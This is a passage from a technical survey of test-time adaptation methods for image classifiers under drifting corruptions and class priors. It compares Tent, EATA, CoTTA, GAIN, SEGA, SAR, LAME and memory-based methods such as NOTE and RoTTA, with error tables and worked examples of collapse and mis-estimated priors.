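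In the original experiments, Tent adapted to one corruption at a time. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, the error was 40.8 percent without adaptation, 17.3 percent with re-estimated normalization and 14.3 percent with Tent. On CIFAR-100-C, the errors were 67.2, 42.6 and 37.3 percent. Averaged over all severities of ImageNet-C, the error was 49.9 percent with re-estimated normalization alone and 44.0 percent with Tent.

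The entropy loss contains no information about which predictions are right. With two classes, let z be the difference between their scores and p the probability of the first class. The derivative of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p), so a step that lowers the entropy always moves z further from zero. If the model gives a boar an 80 percent probability of being a deer, the update pushes that prediction toward deer as strongly as it would for a real deer with the same score. Because all inputs share the same parameters, the update also raises the deer probability for similar boars. Some of them cross the decision boundary, and in the next batch their updates also push predictions toward deer.

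Whether such errors grow depends on how well the classes are separated. Suppose that Tent could change only the shift β in the one-feature example. With class means of 0 and 2, the inputs are as dense at the boundary as on either side of it. If the boundary moves slightly toward one class, more inputs lie on the other side and together push it further in the same direction, until the model gives every input the same label. With means of 0 and 4, few inputs lie between the classes, and a boundary that moves slightly returns to the gap. A corruption that brings the classes closer together can therefore turn a useful loss into a harmful one. Tent's own experiments include a case of this kind, in which a model trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3 percent of photographed house numbers before adaptation and 79.8 percent after it.

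*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes entropy minimization as training on pseudo-labels from a teacher that is updated instantly. It replaces the usual pseudo-label loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the label, with (1 − p^q)/q, where q lies between 0 and 1. The new loss reduces the influence of low-probability labels, and it consistently outperformed entropy minimization on datasets the size of ImageNet. It offers little protection against confident mistakes, because the two losses have nearly the same gradient when p is close to 1.

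### Filtering out unreliable inputs

EATA, from 2022, predicts a label for every input but trains on only some. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), it skips redundant inputs and those with an entropy above a preset threshold. It skips high-entropy inputs because training on them can make the model worse, as *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports. SAR, a related method, sets the threshold at 0.4 ln C for C classes. With 1,000 classes, this is about the entropy of a prediction split evenly among 16 classes.

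EATA also adds a penalty, λ Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_0,i)², for moving parameters away from their source values θ_0. The weight F_i, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on parameter i. Estimating F_i requires a small sample of source data, which the strict online setting does not allow.

*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) found that EATA had the highest average accuracy of the methods it compared, both on single corruptions and on a sequence of them. Results in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) suggest that the penalty helps only on a sequence. On single corruptions of ImageNet-C, a vision transformer reached 65.1 percent accuracy with filtering alone and 62.2 percent with the penalty added. On the sequence of 15 corruptions, the penalty raised accuracy from 64.2 to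 64.9 percent.

An entropy filter removes uncertain mistakes but keeps confident ones. If fog causes the classifier to label a boar as a deer with high confidence, EATA will train on that wrong label.

### Averaged teachers and weight restoration

CoTTA, the method from the 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, tries to improve the pseudo-labels and to limit the damage from wrong ones. It keeps two copies of the network, a student that trains and a teacher that supplies both the pseudo-labels and the final predictions:

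1. The teacher predicts the class probabilities for each input in the batch.
2. If the source model's confidence in an input is below a threshold, the teacher also predicts 32 altered copies of it, with changes such as flips, blur and different colors. The average of these predictions becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The student takes one gradient step toward the pseudo-labels. All its weights can change, not only γ and β.
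4. The teacher's weights θ′ move slightly toward the student's weights θ: θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ, with α close to 1.
5. Each of the student's weights returns to its source value with a probability of 1 percent.

Because of the averaging, a few bad batches hardly affect the teacher. The random restoration limits how long an error can persist, since each weight returns to its source value after 100 steps on average.

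The table gives error rates, in percent, from the original experiments. The first three columns are for sequences of 15 corruptions at severity 5, with abrupt changes from one to the next. In the last column, the severity of each corruption rose from 1 to 5 and fell back to 1 before the next began, and the errors are averaged over ten orders of the corruptions.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C, gradual |
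|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 43.5 | 46.4 | 82.4 | 24.8 |
| Re-estimated normalization | 20.4 | 35.4 | 72.1 | 13.7 |
| Tent | 20.7 | 60.9 | 66.5 | 30.7 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 32.5 | 63.0 | 10.4 |

Normalization and CoTTA kept most of their gains when corruptions changed gradually rather than abruptly. Normalization removed 53 percent of the unadapted model's errors on the abrupt CIFAR-10-C sequence and 45 percent on the gradual one. CoTTA removed 63 percent on the abrupt sequence and 58 percent on the gradual one.

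Tent did worse than no adaptation on the gradual stream, even though the corruptions were milder on average. The stream's length may be the reason, since each corruption passes through nine stages instead of one. If every stage had the usual 10,000 images, Tent made nine times as many updates. So although gradual change did not prevent the poor result, the experiment does not show that it caused it.

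On the abrupt CIFAR-10-C sequence, adding the averaged teacher to Tent reduced the error from 20.7 to 18.3 percent. Adding the altered copies reduced it to 17.4 percent, and then adding restoration reduced it to 16.2 percent. Normalization alone accounts for 23 of the 27 percentage points by which CoTTA improves on the unadapted model.

CoTTA's performance also stayed stable when conditions recurred. On street scenes that cycled ten times through fog, night, rain and snow, its score in fog was 70.9 percent in the first cycle and 70.8 in the last, while Tent's fell from 69.0 to 61.8. However, each condition had only 400 images per cycle. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that CoTTA can also deteriorate on a much longer stream of 100 repetitions of CIFAR-10-C.

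### A different entropy loss

More recent work has changed the entropy loss itself. Ma and colleagues split it into two parts. For class scores z_i with probabilities p_i,

H = −Σ_i p_i z_i + log Σ_i e^(z_i)

Minimizing the first part raises the scores of the classes that already have the highest scores, and minimizing the second limits this increase by lowering every class's score in proportion to its probability.

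They identify two defects in the combination. First, the most certain predictions contribute least to the update. In the two-class case, the push z·p(1 − p) is strongest when the leading class has a probability of about 82 percent, and at 99 percent it is only a fifth as strong. Second, the model becomes biased toward classes that are easy to recognize, even on a balanced stream.

The replacement, AdaDEM, divides the loss for each input by the total size of the first part's gradient, so that near-certain predictions count for more. It also replaces the second part with a penalty based on a running average of past predictions, which discourages predicting the dominant classes. AdaDEM has no settings to tune. A second variant, DEM*, tunes two settings on about 20 percent of the test data with their true labels. A deployed system would not have those labels, so DEM* serves as an estimate of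 how well ordinary entropy minimization could do.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C, in percent, for a vision transformer that scored 38.8 without adaptation. ETA is EATA without the penalty.

| Method | Single corruptions | With AdaDEM | Sequence of 15 | With AdaDEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, plain gradient descent | 53.1 | 61.5 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| Tent, Adam optimizer | 52.7 | 66.2 | 48.5 | 64.4 |
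| SAR | 54.2 | 65.7 | 57.0 | 63.0 |
| ETA | 65.1 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 66.1 |
| EATA | 62.2 | 65.3 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

On the sequence, the choice of optimizer changed Tent's accuracy by ten points, but by little more than one point when Tent used the AdaDEM loss. AdaDEM added less than two points to the accuracy of ETA and EATA, which already exclude many of the inputs that harm Tent's adaptation.

The gains held up less well on a ResNet-50. AdaDEM raised its accuracy from 31.5 to 44.8 percent on single corruptions but only to 37.7 percent on the sequence of corruptions, where Tent scored 31.2 percent. These sequences switched abruptly between corruptions, so they do not test gradual drift.

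### Correcting predictions from accumulated statistics

Instead of training the network, GAIN keeps it frozen and corrects its predictions. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it in *Not Every Correction Helps*, wanted a method that uses past inputs without trusting them blindly. It models the features of each class, taken from the end of the network, as a Gaussian cloud around a center:

1. Each center starts at the classifier's own weights for that class, which count as much as three observed images.
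2. For a new image, GAIN computes a second set of class probabilities, q, from the distances between the image's features and the centers.
3. It then recomputes these probabilities with wider clouds for classes whose centers are less certain. This version serves only to judge q.
4. The final prediction is proportional to s^(1−λ) · q^λ, where s is the source model's prediction. GAIN chooses the λ between 0 and 1 that scores best under the judging version, so it can reject the correction, apply part of it or adopt it fully.
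5. After the batch, the final predictions update the centers and the spread of the clouds. An image counts for less if the source model gave its final label a low probability.

GAIN also lowers the assumed share of any class that it has predicted often, which suits a balanced stream.

Zhang and colleagues compared it with other methods on the four arrangements of ImageNet-C described earlier. The table gives percentage accuracy at severity 5 for a vision transformer with batches of 64. NEO re-centers the network's internal features without training, much as normalization does. REM is a more stable form of entropy minimization.

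| Method | Abrupt sequence | Irregular recurrence | Mixed corruptions | Ten cycles, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 44.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| CoTTA | 45.2 | 44.6 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| NEO | 56.0 | 56.1 | 56.7 | 56.1 |
| REM | 60.8 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 61.7 |
| GAIN | 61.9 | 61.8 | 59.0 | 62.5 |

CoTTA's advantage almost disappeared on three of the four streams. Most of its improvement in 2022 came from re-estimating batch-normalization statistics, which this network does not have. But re-centering the features gained about 12 points regardless of how the corruptions were arranged.

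GAIN had the highest accuracy in the table on every stream except the mixed one, where REM was half a point ahead. But over all five severities of the mixed stream, GAIN averaged 71.5 percent and REM 70.4. GAIN's accuracy over the repeated cycles rose from 61.9 percent in the first cycle to about 62.5 percent in the later ones.

The published update rules never discount old images, so the centers gradually become averages over all the corruptions so far. This may explain why irregular recurrence did not harm GAIN. GAIN may also do worse under smooth drift, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. If a lens keeps getting dirtier, each new image would move the centers less than the one before, and the centers would fall further and further behind the current corruption.

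Most of GAIN's improvement comes from the class statistics. On the abrupt sequence, always adopting the full correction gave 58.6 percent accuracy and the best fixed λ gave 61.0. Choosing λ for each image added only 0.9 points to that, but it improved calibration more. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.0 points, compared with at least 8.9 for any fixed λ above zero. REM's gap grew from 8.5 to 13.7 points over the ten cycles, although its accuracy held steady. Calibration matters to anyone who also wants to correct for class priors, because that correction requires calibrated probabilities.

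### Adapting to one input at a time

A camera that must classify each picture as it arrives has no batch to average over. Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting*, designed SEGA for this case. It measures how much a prediction depends on small parts of the image:

1. Make two further versions of the image, with random blocks covering about 10 and 20 percent of it.
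2. Compute the entropy of the prediction for all three versions. The sensitivity is the average absolute change in entropy from one version to the next.
3. Keep a running average of the sensitivity. If it exceeds seven times its lowest value so far, restore all the source weights.
4. Skip training on the image if its sensitivity is in the lowest 20 percent of those seen so far, because the model is already stable on it.
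5. Otherwise, take one gradient step that makes the three predictions more confident and more alike.

The reset rule relies on the observation that covering part of an image disturbs a model's predictions more as the model begins to give a few answers with too much confidence. Doloriel and colleagues present this as a heuristic, not a proven property.

On the abrupt sequence at severity 5, SEGA reduced the error on ImageNet-C from 55.8 to 37.1 percent. RDumb, which resets the model at regular intervals, reached 40.8 percent. On CIFAR-10-C, SEGA reduced the error from 28.2 to 10.8 percent, and the next best method, M2A, reached 11.1 percent. Doloriel and colleagues tuned SEGA on ImageNet-C and kept the same settings for CIFAR-10-C, so the CIFAR-10-C result is better evidence that SEGA generalizes.

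When the corruptions were interleaved image by image, M2A's error on ImageNet-C rose to 89.6 percent, far above the unadapted model's 53.6 percent. SEGA's error was 39.7 percent, an improvement of 13.9 points over the unadapted model, compared with 18.7 points on the abrupt sequence. On CIFAR-10-C, SEGA's improvement was about the same on both sequences.

Resets account for most of this stability. Without resets or skipping, the error on the abrupt ImageNet-C sequence was 62.2 percent, higher than with no adaptation. Adding only resets lowered it to 37.7 percent, within one percentage point of the full method.

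Under smooth drift, the same rule could make SEGA repeatedly discard useful adaptation. The threshold depends on the lowest sensitivity so far, which would probably occur while a deployed camera's lens was clean. As the lens got dirtier, sensitivity might rise simply because the images were harder. The experiments all began at severity 5, so they could not reveal this problem. Doloriel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests on artificially corrupted fish images do not capture gradual changes in light or the slow growth of organisms on an underwater camera.

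SEGA and GAIN both started from an unadapted accuracy of 44.2 percent on ImageNet-C, so their results are roughly comparable. Given one image at a time, SEGA reached 62.9 percent and GAIN reached 60.2 percent. SEGA runs the network three times per image and trains it on about 69 percent of the images, while GAIN runs it once per image and never trains it.

### Reweighting the source data

Under covariate shift in the strict sense, where p(y|x) stays fixed, one can instead retrain the classifier on the old labeled data, reweighted to match current inputs. Suppose that dusk pictures made up 10 percent of the training data but make up 40 percent of the current stream. Each old dusk picture would then receive a weight of 4, and every other picture a weight of 2/3. In general, each source example receives the weight r_t(x) = p_t(x)/p_0(x), called the density ratio.

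*Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents ACCOUS, a method that tracks this ratio as it changes. ACCOUS can use a logistic regression trained to distinguish current inputs from source inputs, since the odds it assigns give the ratio. A single time step provides too few inputs for this, so ACCOUS runs several estimators with different lengths of history and combines them, much as ATLAS combines step sizes. The average extra loss per step is of order V_T^(1/3) · T^(−1/3), where V_T now stands for the total change in the input distribution. This ignores logarithmic factors and an error that depends on the amount of source data. ATLAS has the same rate for label shift.

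The guarantee requires p(y|x) to stay fixed, and the corruption in the one-feature example violates this. An input with the value 1 is equally likely to come from either class in clean data, but has an 88 percent chance of belonging to the first class after the corruption adds 1 to every input. Reweighting clean examples cannot correct for this, because those with the value 1 remain evenly split between the classes whatever their weight. The best boundary for the reweighted examples is therefore still 1, and accuracy on corrupted inputs stays at 74 percent.

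The guarantee also requires the density ratio to stay below a fixed bound. Severe noise produces images that almost never occur in clean training data, so the ratio is very large for the current inputs and close to zero for almost every stored example. The examples that keep any weight are too few, and too unlike the noisy images, to train on. Reweighting is better suited to a stream that moves among conditions the training data already cover, such as day and dusk.

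## Diagnosing failures when priors and corruptions drift together

Methods that track class priors assume that each class looks as it did in training, while most methods that correct for corruption assume that the classes stay about equally common. When priors and corruptions drift together, each change distorts the correction for the other.

### Prior estimates from an outdated confusion matrix

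In the two-class example, suppose class A makes up 80 percent of a corrupted stream. The model labels half of the As and a quarter of the Bs as A, so the share labeled A is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. BBSE with the clean confusion matrix then estimates A's share as (0.45 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.36. If the classes were equally common in training, the correction raises the threshold for answering A from 0.5 to 0.64, although As outnumber Bs four to one. The correction can only change answers from A to B. Eight in nine of the inputs that the model labels A are As, so the changes lower accuracy unless the inputs between the two thresholds are mostly Bs.

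A matrix measured on corrupted inputs would give (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.80, the true share. The clean matrix gives an estimate of about 0.07 + 0.36π, where π is the true share. This estimate stays between 7 and 43 percent whatever the class mix, so A never appears to be the majority. The same error can also create false drift. If A stays at 80 percent while the inputs alternate between clean and corrupted, the estimate alternates between 80 and 36 percent. Trackers such as ATLAS would follow this false drift, and averaging would not remove it.

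In the one-feature example, correcting for a prior shift that did not happen lowers accuracy. Class A has a mean of 0, class B has a mean of 2, and the two are equally common. When a corruption adds 1 to every input, the unadapted model labels 74 percent of inputs B, and BBSE estimates that 85 percent are B. Correcting for that estimate moves the boundary from 1 to 0.13, but the best boundary is now 2. Accuracy falls from 74 to 60 percent, while the best boundary would have raised it to 84 percent.

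### Normalization with unequal classes

Re-estimated normalization handles that corruption perfectly when the classes are equally common. But if A makes up 90 percent of the inputs, the mean of a clean batch is 0.2 instead of 1. Subtracting it moves the boundary to 0.2, and the model mistakes 42 percent of As for Bs. The table shows accuracy in percent for a stream with 90 percent A.

| Change to the inputs | Unadapted | Re-centered |
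|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 62 |
| 1 added to every input | 55 | 62 |
| 1 subtracted from every input | 93 | 62 |

Re-centering gives the same accuracy in all three cases because it removes the corruption completely and leaves only the error due to the class mix. Whether it helps depends on how much the corruption had lowered accuracy. In the last row, the corruption happens to move the boundary almost exactly where a correction for 90 percent A would put it, so removing the corruption lowers accuracy.

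When class A makes up a share π of the inputs, re-centering misplaces the boundary by 2π − 1. At 90 percent, the error is 0.8, so re-centering helps only if the corruption has moved the inputs by more than 0.8 in the harmful direction. At 60 percent, the error is 0.2, which lowers accuracy by less than two points. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* likewise found that re-estimation gives a significant benefit only for a narrow set of shifts and lowers accuracy in some settings.

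Normalization also distorts the predicted class mix that a prior tracker uses. On the clean stream, where 90 percent of inputs are A, the re-centered model labels only 52 percent as A. BBSE with the source model's confusion matrix would then estimate A's share at 54 percent and make almost no correction.

### Entropy minimization and frequent classes

Entropy minimization pushes the decision boundary away from the inputs in each batch. In the one-feature example with fixed normalization statistics, the pushes from classes A and B cancel if the classes are equally common. If 90 percent of the inputs are A, the first update is 80 percent as strong as it would be with an all-A batch, and it enlarges the region that the model labels A.

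The updates help at first, because the best boundary when 90 percent of the stream is A is at 2.1. But they keep moving the boundary past that point until the model labels everything A. Its accuracy is then 90 percent, compared with 84 for the unadapted model, so the collapse can look like an improvement until the class mix changes. If A later drops to 10 percent of the stream, accuracy also drops to 10 percent.

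A short run of one class can start the same process. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* with two batches that contain only one class. The decision boundary moves away from that class and past the other one, so the model mislabels the other class when it appears. Li and colleagues call this local overfitting, and list it alongside inaccurate normalization statistics, error accumulation and the loss of what the source model had learned.

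### Several explanations for the same inputs

It would be safer to find out which drift has occurred before correcting for it, but unlabeled inputs may not contain the answer. Suppose that a camera photographs hares and foxes, which were equally common in training. In the training pictures, 80 percent of hares and 20 percent of foxes looked pale. Now 74 percent of all pictures are pale. At least three explanations fit:

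| Explanation | Hares among all pictures | Hares among pale pictures | Hares among dark pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the priors changed | 90% | 97% | 69% |
| Strict covariate shift | 64% | 80% | 20% |
| Snow made 95% of hares and 53% of foxes look pale | 50% | 64% | 10% |

The best label for a dark picture is "hare" under the first explanation and "fox" under the other two. Collecting more unlabeled pictures would only confirm that 74 percent are pale. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) describes the general problem. Even if the inputs have exactly the same distribution as in training, their labels could have changed arbitrarily, so nobody can estimate the model's accuracy without further assumptions.

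The distribution of the inputs, which holds more detail than the predicted labels, can at least rule out some explanations. In the one-feature example, the added 1 led BBSE to estimate that class B had risen to 85 percent. If that were true, 13.5 percent of inputs would exceed 3, but 26 percent do, so a change of priors alone cannot explain the stream. The predicted labels cannot reveal this, because with two classes some prior nearly always reproduces their shares exactly.

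An explanation can fit the observed data well and still be wrong. In *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, Tasche gives an example with a continuous label and an input that takes only two values. Expectation-maximization, started from three different guesses, matched the observed inputs almost perfectly each time but produced three clearly different label distributions, and a strict covariate shift gave a fourth.

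### Factorizable and sparse joint shift

Some researchers make the problem tractable by allowing both kinds of change but restricting how they combine. *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022) assumes that the ratio of the current distribution to the source distribution is the product of a factor for the input and a factor for the class:

p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y) = u(x) · v(y)

The shift is a label shift when u is constant and a strict covariate shift when v is constant. Bayes' rule gives p_t(y|x) ∝ p_s(y|x) · v(y), so a single set of class weights corrects every prediction. This is the formula for correcting priors, except that v need not equal the ratio of the new priors to the old.

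The corruption in the one-feature example fits this model. Adding 1 to every input multiplies the odds of class A by e², or about 7.4, at every value of x. The right weights are therefore those for a stream that is 88 percent A, even though the classes are still equally common. Tasche shows that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a strict covariate shift. Here, the label shift would raise A to 88 percent, and the covariate shift would change the mix of inputs until A was back at 50 percent.

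Unlabeled inputs do not determine u and v uniquely. Tasche narrows the choice by requiring u to average 1 over the source inputs of each class, which makes v equal to the ratio of priors. One can then search for a solution with expectation-maximization. But in the one-feature example, the average of the true u over B is 7.4 times its average over A, so this requirement would exclude the true u. Added noise falls outside the model because it weakens the evidence by an amount that varies with x, which no single set of class weights can correct.

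Sparse joint shift, which Chen and colleagues introduced, allows the priors and a few features x_I to change together. The remaining features must keep their source distribution once the class and x_I are known:

p_t(x_rest | x_I, y) = p_s(x_rest | x_I, y)

Customers may become more likely to cancel a service in some states and less likely in others, while those who cancel in a given state otherwise resemble those who cancelled there before. On real datasets with natural shifts, the method reduced the error in estimated accuracy by up to 66 percent relative to standard approaches.

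*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) interprets the solution as a confusion-matrix estimate made separately for each value of x_I. Suppose the corrupted inputs in the two-class example are night pictures, and the held-out source data include labeled night pictures. Applying the confusion matrix for night pictures to these inputs turns the predicted share of 0.45 into the correct 0.80. The system can then correct each prediction with the ratio p_t(y|x_I) / p_s(y|x_I) instead of the ratio of overall priors.

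This approach fails if the shifted features contain all the information that the inputs provide about the class. If the model could recognize a nocturnal species only by the darkness of the picture, its predictions on night pictures would provide no further information about the species mix. The approach can also fail if too many features can shift. Chen and colleagues show that if more than half can shift, two candidate explanations might share no unshifted feature that could be used to decide between them.

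Fog changes nearly every pixel, so the shift it causes isn't sparse in the raw image. Tasche's version of the definition also covers shifts in a function of the features, such as an image's overall brightness. An operator could use this version for fog if one measured quantity, such as haziness, captured the whole change and the source data included labeled pictures at each level of haze. Neither model of joint shift covers inputs that could never have occurred in the source data, such as those produced by a new and severe corruption.

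### LAME and output-only correction

Experiments from 2022 and 2023 confirmed that these failures occur in real networks. Boudiaf and colleagues ran entropy minimization at three learning rates on a stream of images sorted by class. The model collapsed at two of them, but this could not be detected from the entropy curves because the loss falls whether the model improves or deteriorates. They also built 12 validation streams with different combinations of corruption, class imbalance and ordering. Settings tuned for one stream could reduce accuracy on another to as much as 66 points below that of the unadapted model.

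They concluded that it is safer to leave the network alone and correct only its outputs. Their method, LAME, encourages similar images in a batch to receive the same label:

1. Run the source model on the batch to get the probability q_ik of class k for each image i.
2. Compute a similarity w_ij between the features of each pair of images.
3. Start with z_ik = q_ik, then repeatedly set z_ik in proportion to q_ik · exp(Σ_j w_ij z_jk) until the values settle.

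For example, suppose an image has a 40 percent probability of being a deer and a 60 percent probability of being a boar. If its similarities to other images add up to 1 and all of those images are certainly deer, one update multiplies its odds of being a deer by e, which raises the probability to 64 percent. Similar images of a lingering herd therefore provide useful evidence for classifying each one. LAME carries nothing over to the next batch, so errors cannot build up across batches.

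Averaged over seven test streams, a ResNet-50 scored 52.1 percent without adaptation, 49.7 with Tent and 55.7 with LAME. With the same settings, a differently trained ResNet-50 scored 53.4 percent without adaptation, 28.5 with Tent and 57.7 with LAME. LAME can exploit the order of a stream, and it gained 6.7 points on average when the images arrived in correlated order. On shuffled, corrupted images with balanced classes it gained nothing, and at worst lost about half a point, because it cannot repair features that a corruption has damaged.

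### SAR and batch-independent normalization

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, kept training the network but looked for the source of the instability. They tested three kinds of stream on ImageNet-C at severity 5: images with a single corruption arriving in class order, a mix of all 15 corruptions, and images arriving one at a time. All three interfere with batch statistics.

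They therefore compared batch normalization with group and layer normalization, neither of which depends on the batch. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Network and method | Class order | Mixed corruptions | One image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm: unadapted | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Tent | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, group norm: unadapted | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
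| Tent | 22.0 | 13.4 | 21.5 |
| SAR | 37.2 | 38.3 | 34.5 |
| Vision transformer, layer norm: unadapted | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 47.3 | 16.5 | 47.7 |
| SAR | 58.0 | 57.1 | 56.3 |

Replacing batch normalization removed Tent's worst failures, but severe corruption alone can still cause collapse. On shuffled images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, where neither class order nor batch size could explain the failure, the ResNet-50 with group normalization collapsed to predicting a single class. Its gradients grew sharply and then shrank almost to zero. At severity 3, the gradients stayed stable and the model worked well.

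SAR, the method in the table, adds three safeguards to entropy minimization. It skips high-entropy inputs, which removes some of those with large gradients. It also looks for parameters at which a small disturbance hardly changes the entropy, so that one bad update does less harm:

min_θ max_(‖ε‖ ≤ ρ) H(θ + ε)

SAR takes a trial step of length ρ in the direction that raises the entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the parameters from before the trial step. It restores the source parameters if a running average of the entropy becomes abnormally low, which happens after a collapse.

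On the class-ordered streams, the entropy filter raised the transformer's accuracy from 47.6 to 53.1 percent, the search for flat regions raised it to 54.5, and resets raised it to 58.2. The resets helped only under snow and frost, where the other safeguards had failed. Despite the gains in average accuracy, SAR with group normalization reduced accuracy from 40.4 to 23.9 percent under snow and from 18.7 to 7.1 percent under elastic distortion.

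### Later evidence on collapse

A follow-up by Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, looked for earlier warnings inside the network. One is feature redundancy, which measures how strongly the network's features are correlated with one another. For D features with correlations C_ij over a batch, it is

R = Σ_(i≠j) C_ij² / (D − 1)

The other is inequity. The network averages the features of all inputs in a batch and classifies the average. If p′ is the resulting vector of probabilities over K classes, then

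I = log K + Σ_c p′_c log p′_c

Inequity is zero if the average input is equally likely to belong to any class, and log K if the model assigns it to one class with certainty. On shuffled images with severe Gaussian noise, inequity grew increasingly fast early in adaptation, before the collapse. Redundancy stayed level while accuracy was still improving, then rose steeply. Both remained stable at severity 3.

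When a stream contains runs of one class, inequity would give false alarms, because the average features of a batch of deer images should look like those of a deer. The paper's new method, SAR², avoids this by keeping a running average of the features for each predicted class and computing both measures from those averages. During training, it penalizes high values of either measure. On a continuous stream with unequal classes, the paper reports a 21.9 percent gain in accuracy over SAR for the ResNet-50 with group normalization.

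Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, explain why runs of one class resemble small batches. If the dependence between inputs decays by a factor r with each step, then in their bound a batch of B inputs is equivalent to B / C independent ones, where C = 1 + 4√r / (1 − √r). At r = 0.25, C is 5, so a batch of 64 is equivalent to about 13 independent inputs. At r = 0.81, it is equivalent to fewer than two. Larger effective batches would reduce the noise, but even parameters that perfectly minimize an unsupervised loss may classify badly.

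### Telling the causes apart

An operator can detect many of these failures by running the unchanged source model beside the adapted one and comparing how often the two predict each class. A narrowing histogram of predicted classes is the usual sign of collapse, but it can also reflect a real change in the stream. The source model helps separate these cases because adaptation cannot affect it.

| Likely cause | Predicted classes | Check |
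|---|---|---|
| Changed priors | The source model's histogram changes | Source outputs, reweighted to the estimated priors, match the current outputs in detail |
| Corruption | The source model's histogram changes | The same reweighting leaves a clear mismatch |
| Normalization distorted by the class mix | The adapted histogram is closer to the training mix than the source model's | Answers change when the same images are processed in a batch balanced by predicted class |
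| Collapse during training | The adapted histogram narrows but the source model's does not | The adapted model predicts few classes on stored, balanced clean images |

Testing whether changed priors alone explain the drift requires the full predicted probabilities or the features, because some set of priors can often match the shares of predicted labels even when something else has changed. If no set of priors fits the data, something besides the priors has changed, but the priors may have changed as well.

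Distorted normalization is easy to miss because it makes the histogram of predicted labels look more normal. On the clean one-feature stream with 90 percent A, the source model labels 77 percent of inputs A, while the re-centered model labels 52 percent A, close to the even split in training. If the corruption also adds 1 to every input, the source model labels 45 percent A and the re-centered model still labels 52 percent A, so A's dominance is not visible in either histogram.

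Diagnosing such cases requires labels, but only a few. In the corrupted two-class stream, BBSE estimated A's share at 36 percent when it was really 80 percent. In a random sample of 25 labeled inputs, an operator would expect about 9 As if the estimate were right and 20 if the true share were 80 percent, with a standard deviation of only about 2 in either case. The source model would recognize about 10 of those 20 As, compared with 18 if the inputs were clean, which suggests that corruption caused the bad estimate.

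## Keeping adaptation balanced across classes

When images of a deer herd fill several batches in a row, an adapting model trains almost entirely on deer. One remedy is to store past images and train on a selection with similar numbers from each class. Another is to keep training on the latest images but adjust their pseudo-labels so that no class dominates.

### The balanced memory in NOTE

Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, used a memory of 64 images. Their method predicts the class of each new image at once, then decides whether to store it:

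1. If the memory has a free slot, the image enters it with its predicted class.
2. If the memory is full, NOTE finds the predicted class with the most stored images. A new image from any other class replaces a random image of that largest class.
3. A new image from the largest class replaces a random image of its own class with probability m/n, where m is the number stored and n is the number seen so far.

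Step 3 is reservoir sampling. It gives early and late images of a class roughly the same chance of being in the memory, so one herd can't fill all the deer slots.

After every 64 images, NOTE takes one entropy-minimization step on the memory, changing only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers. It also moves the stored normalization statistics 1 percent of the way toward those of the memory. At that rate, the stored statistics take 69 updates, or about 4,400 images, to move halfway to new conditions. In the meantime, modified normalization layers correct any image whose feature statistics are far from the stored ones. Gong and colleagues built these layers into the source model during training, so NOTE does not suit a model that cannot be retrained.

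On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, with images arriving in runs of the same class, the error was 42.3 percent without adaptation, 76.4 percent with Tent and 21.1 percent with NOTE. On three streams in their natural order (driving scenes with artificial rain, and two sets of readings from wearable sensors and phones), the average error was 41.7 percent without adaptation, 53.2 percent with Tent and 35.8 percent with NOTE.

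Balancing the classes contributed little to these results. Averaged over CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the error was 34.0 percent with the balanced memory and 34.3 percent with reservoir sampling, which ignores the predicted class. Each class was equally common over the whole stream, so a sample spread evenly over time was already close to balanced. A stream in which some classes stayed more common throughout would have been a harder test.

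Reservoir sampling also replaces old samples slowly. If a camera has taken 1,000 pictures of deer in clear weather, it must take another 1,000 in fog before foggy pictures fill half of the deer slots.

### Recent and confident images in RoTTA

In 2023, Yuan, Xie and Li, in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, tested NOTE on a sequence of 15 corruptions in which images also arrived in runs. On CIFAR-100-C, its error rose from 45.7 percent on the first corruption to 98.2 percent on the last. Their own method, RoTTA, gives each class an equal quota of the memory's N slots and scores every stored image by

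H = 1 / (1 + e^(−A/N)) + U / ln C

where A is the number of images that have arrived since, U is the entropy of the prediction and C is the number of classes. Images with high scores leave first:

1. If the new image's predicted class is below its quota and the memory has room, the image enters.
2. If the class is below its quota but the memory is full, the new image competes with the highest-scoring image of the largest class.
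3. If the class has reached its quota, the new image competes with the highest-scoring image of its own class.
4. The new image replaces its competitor only if its own score is lower.

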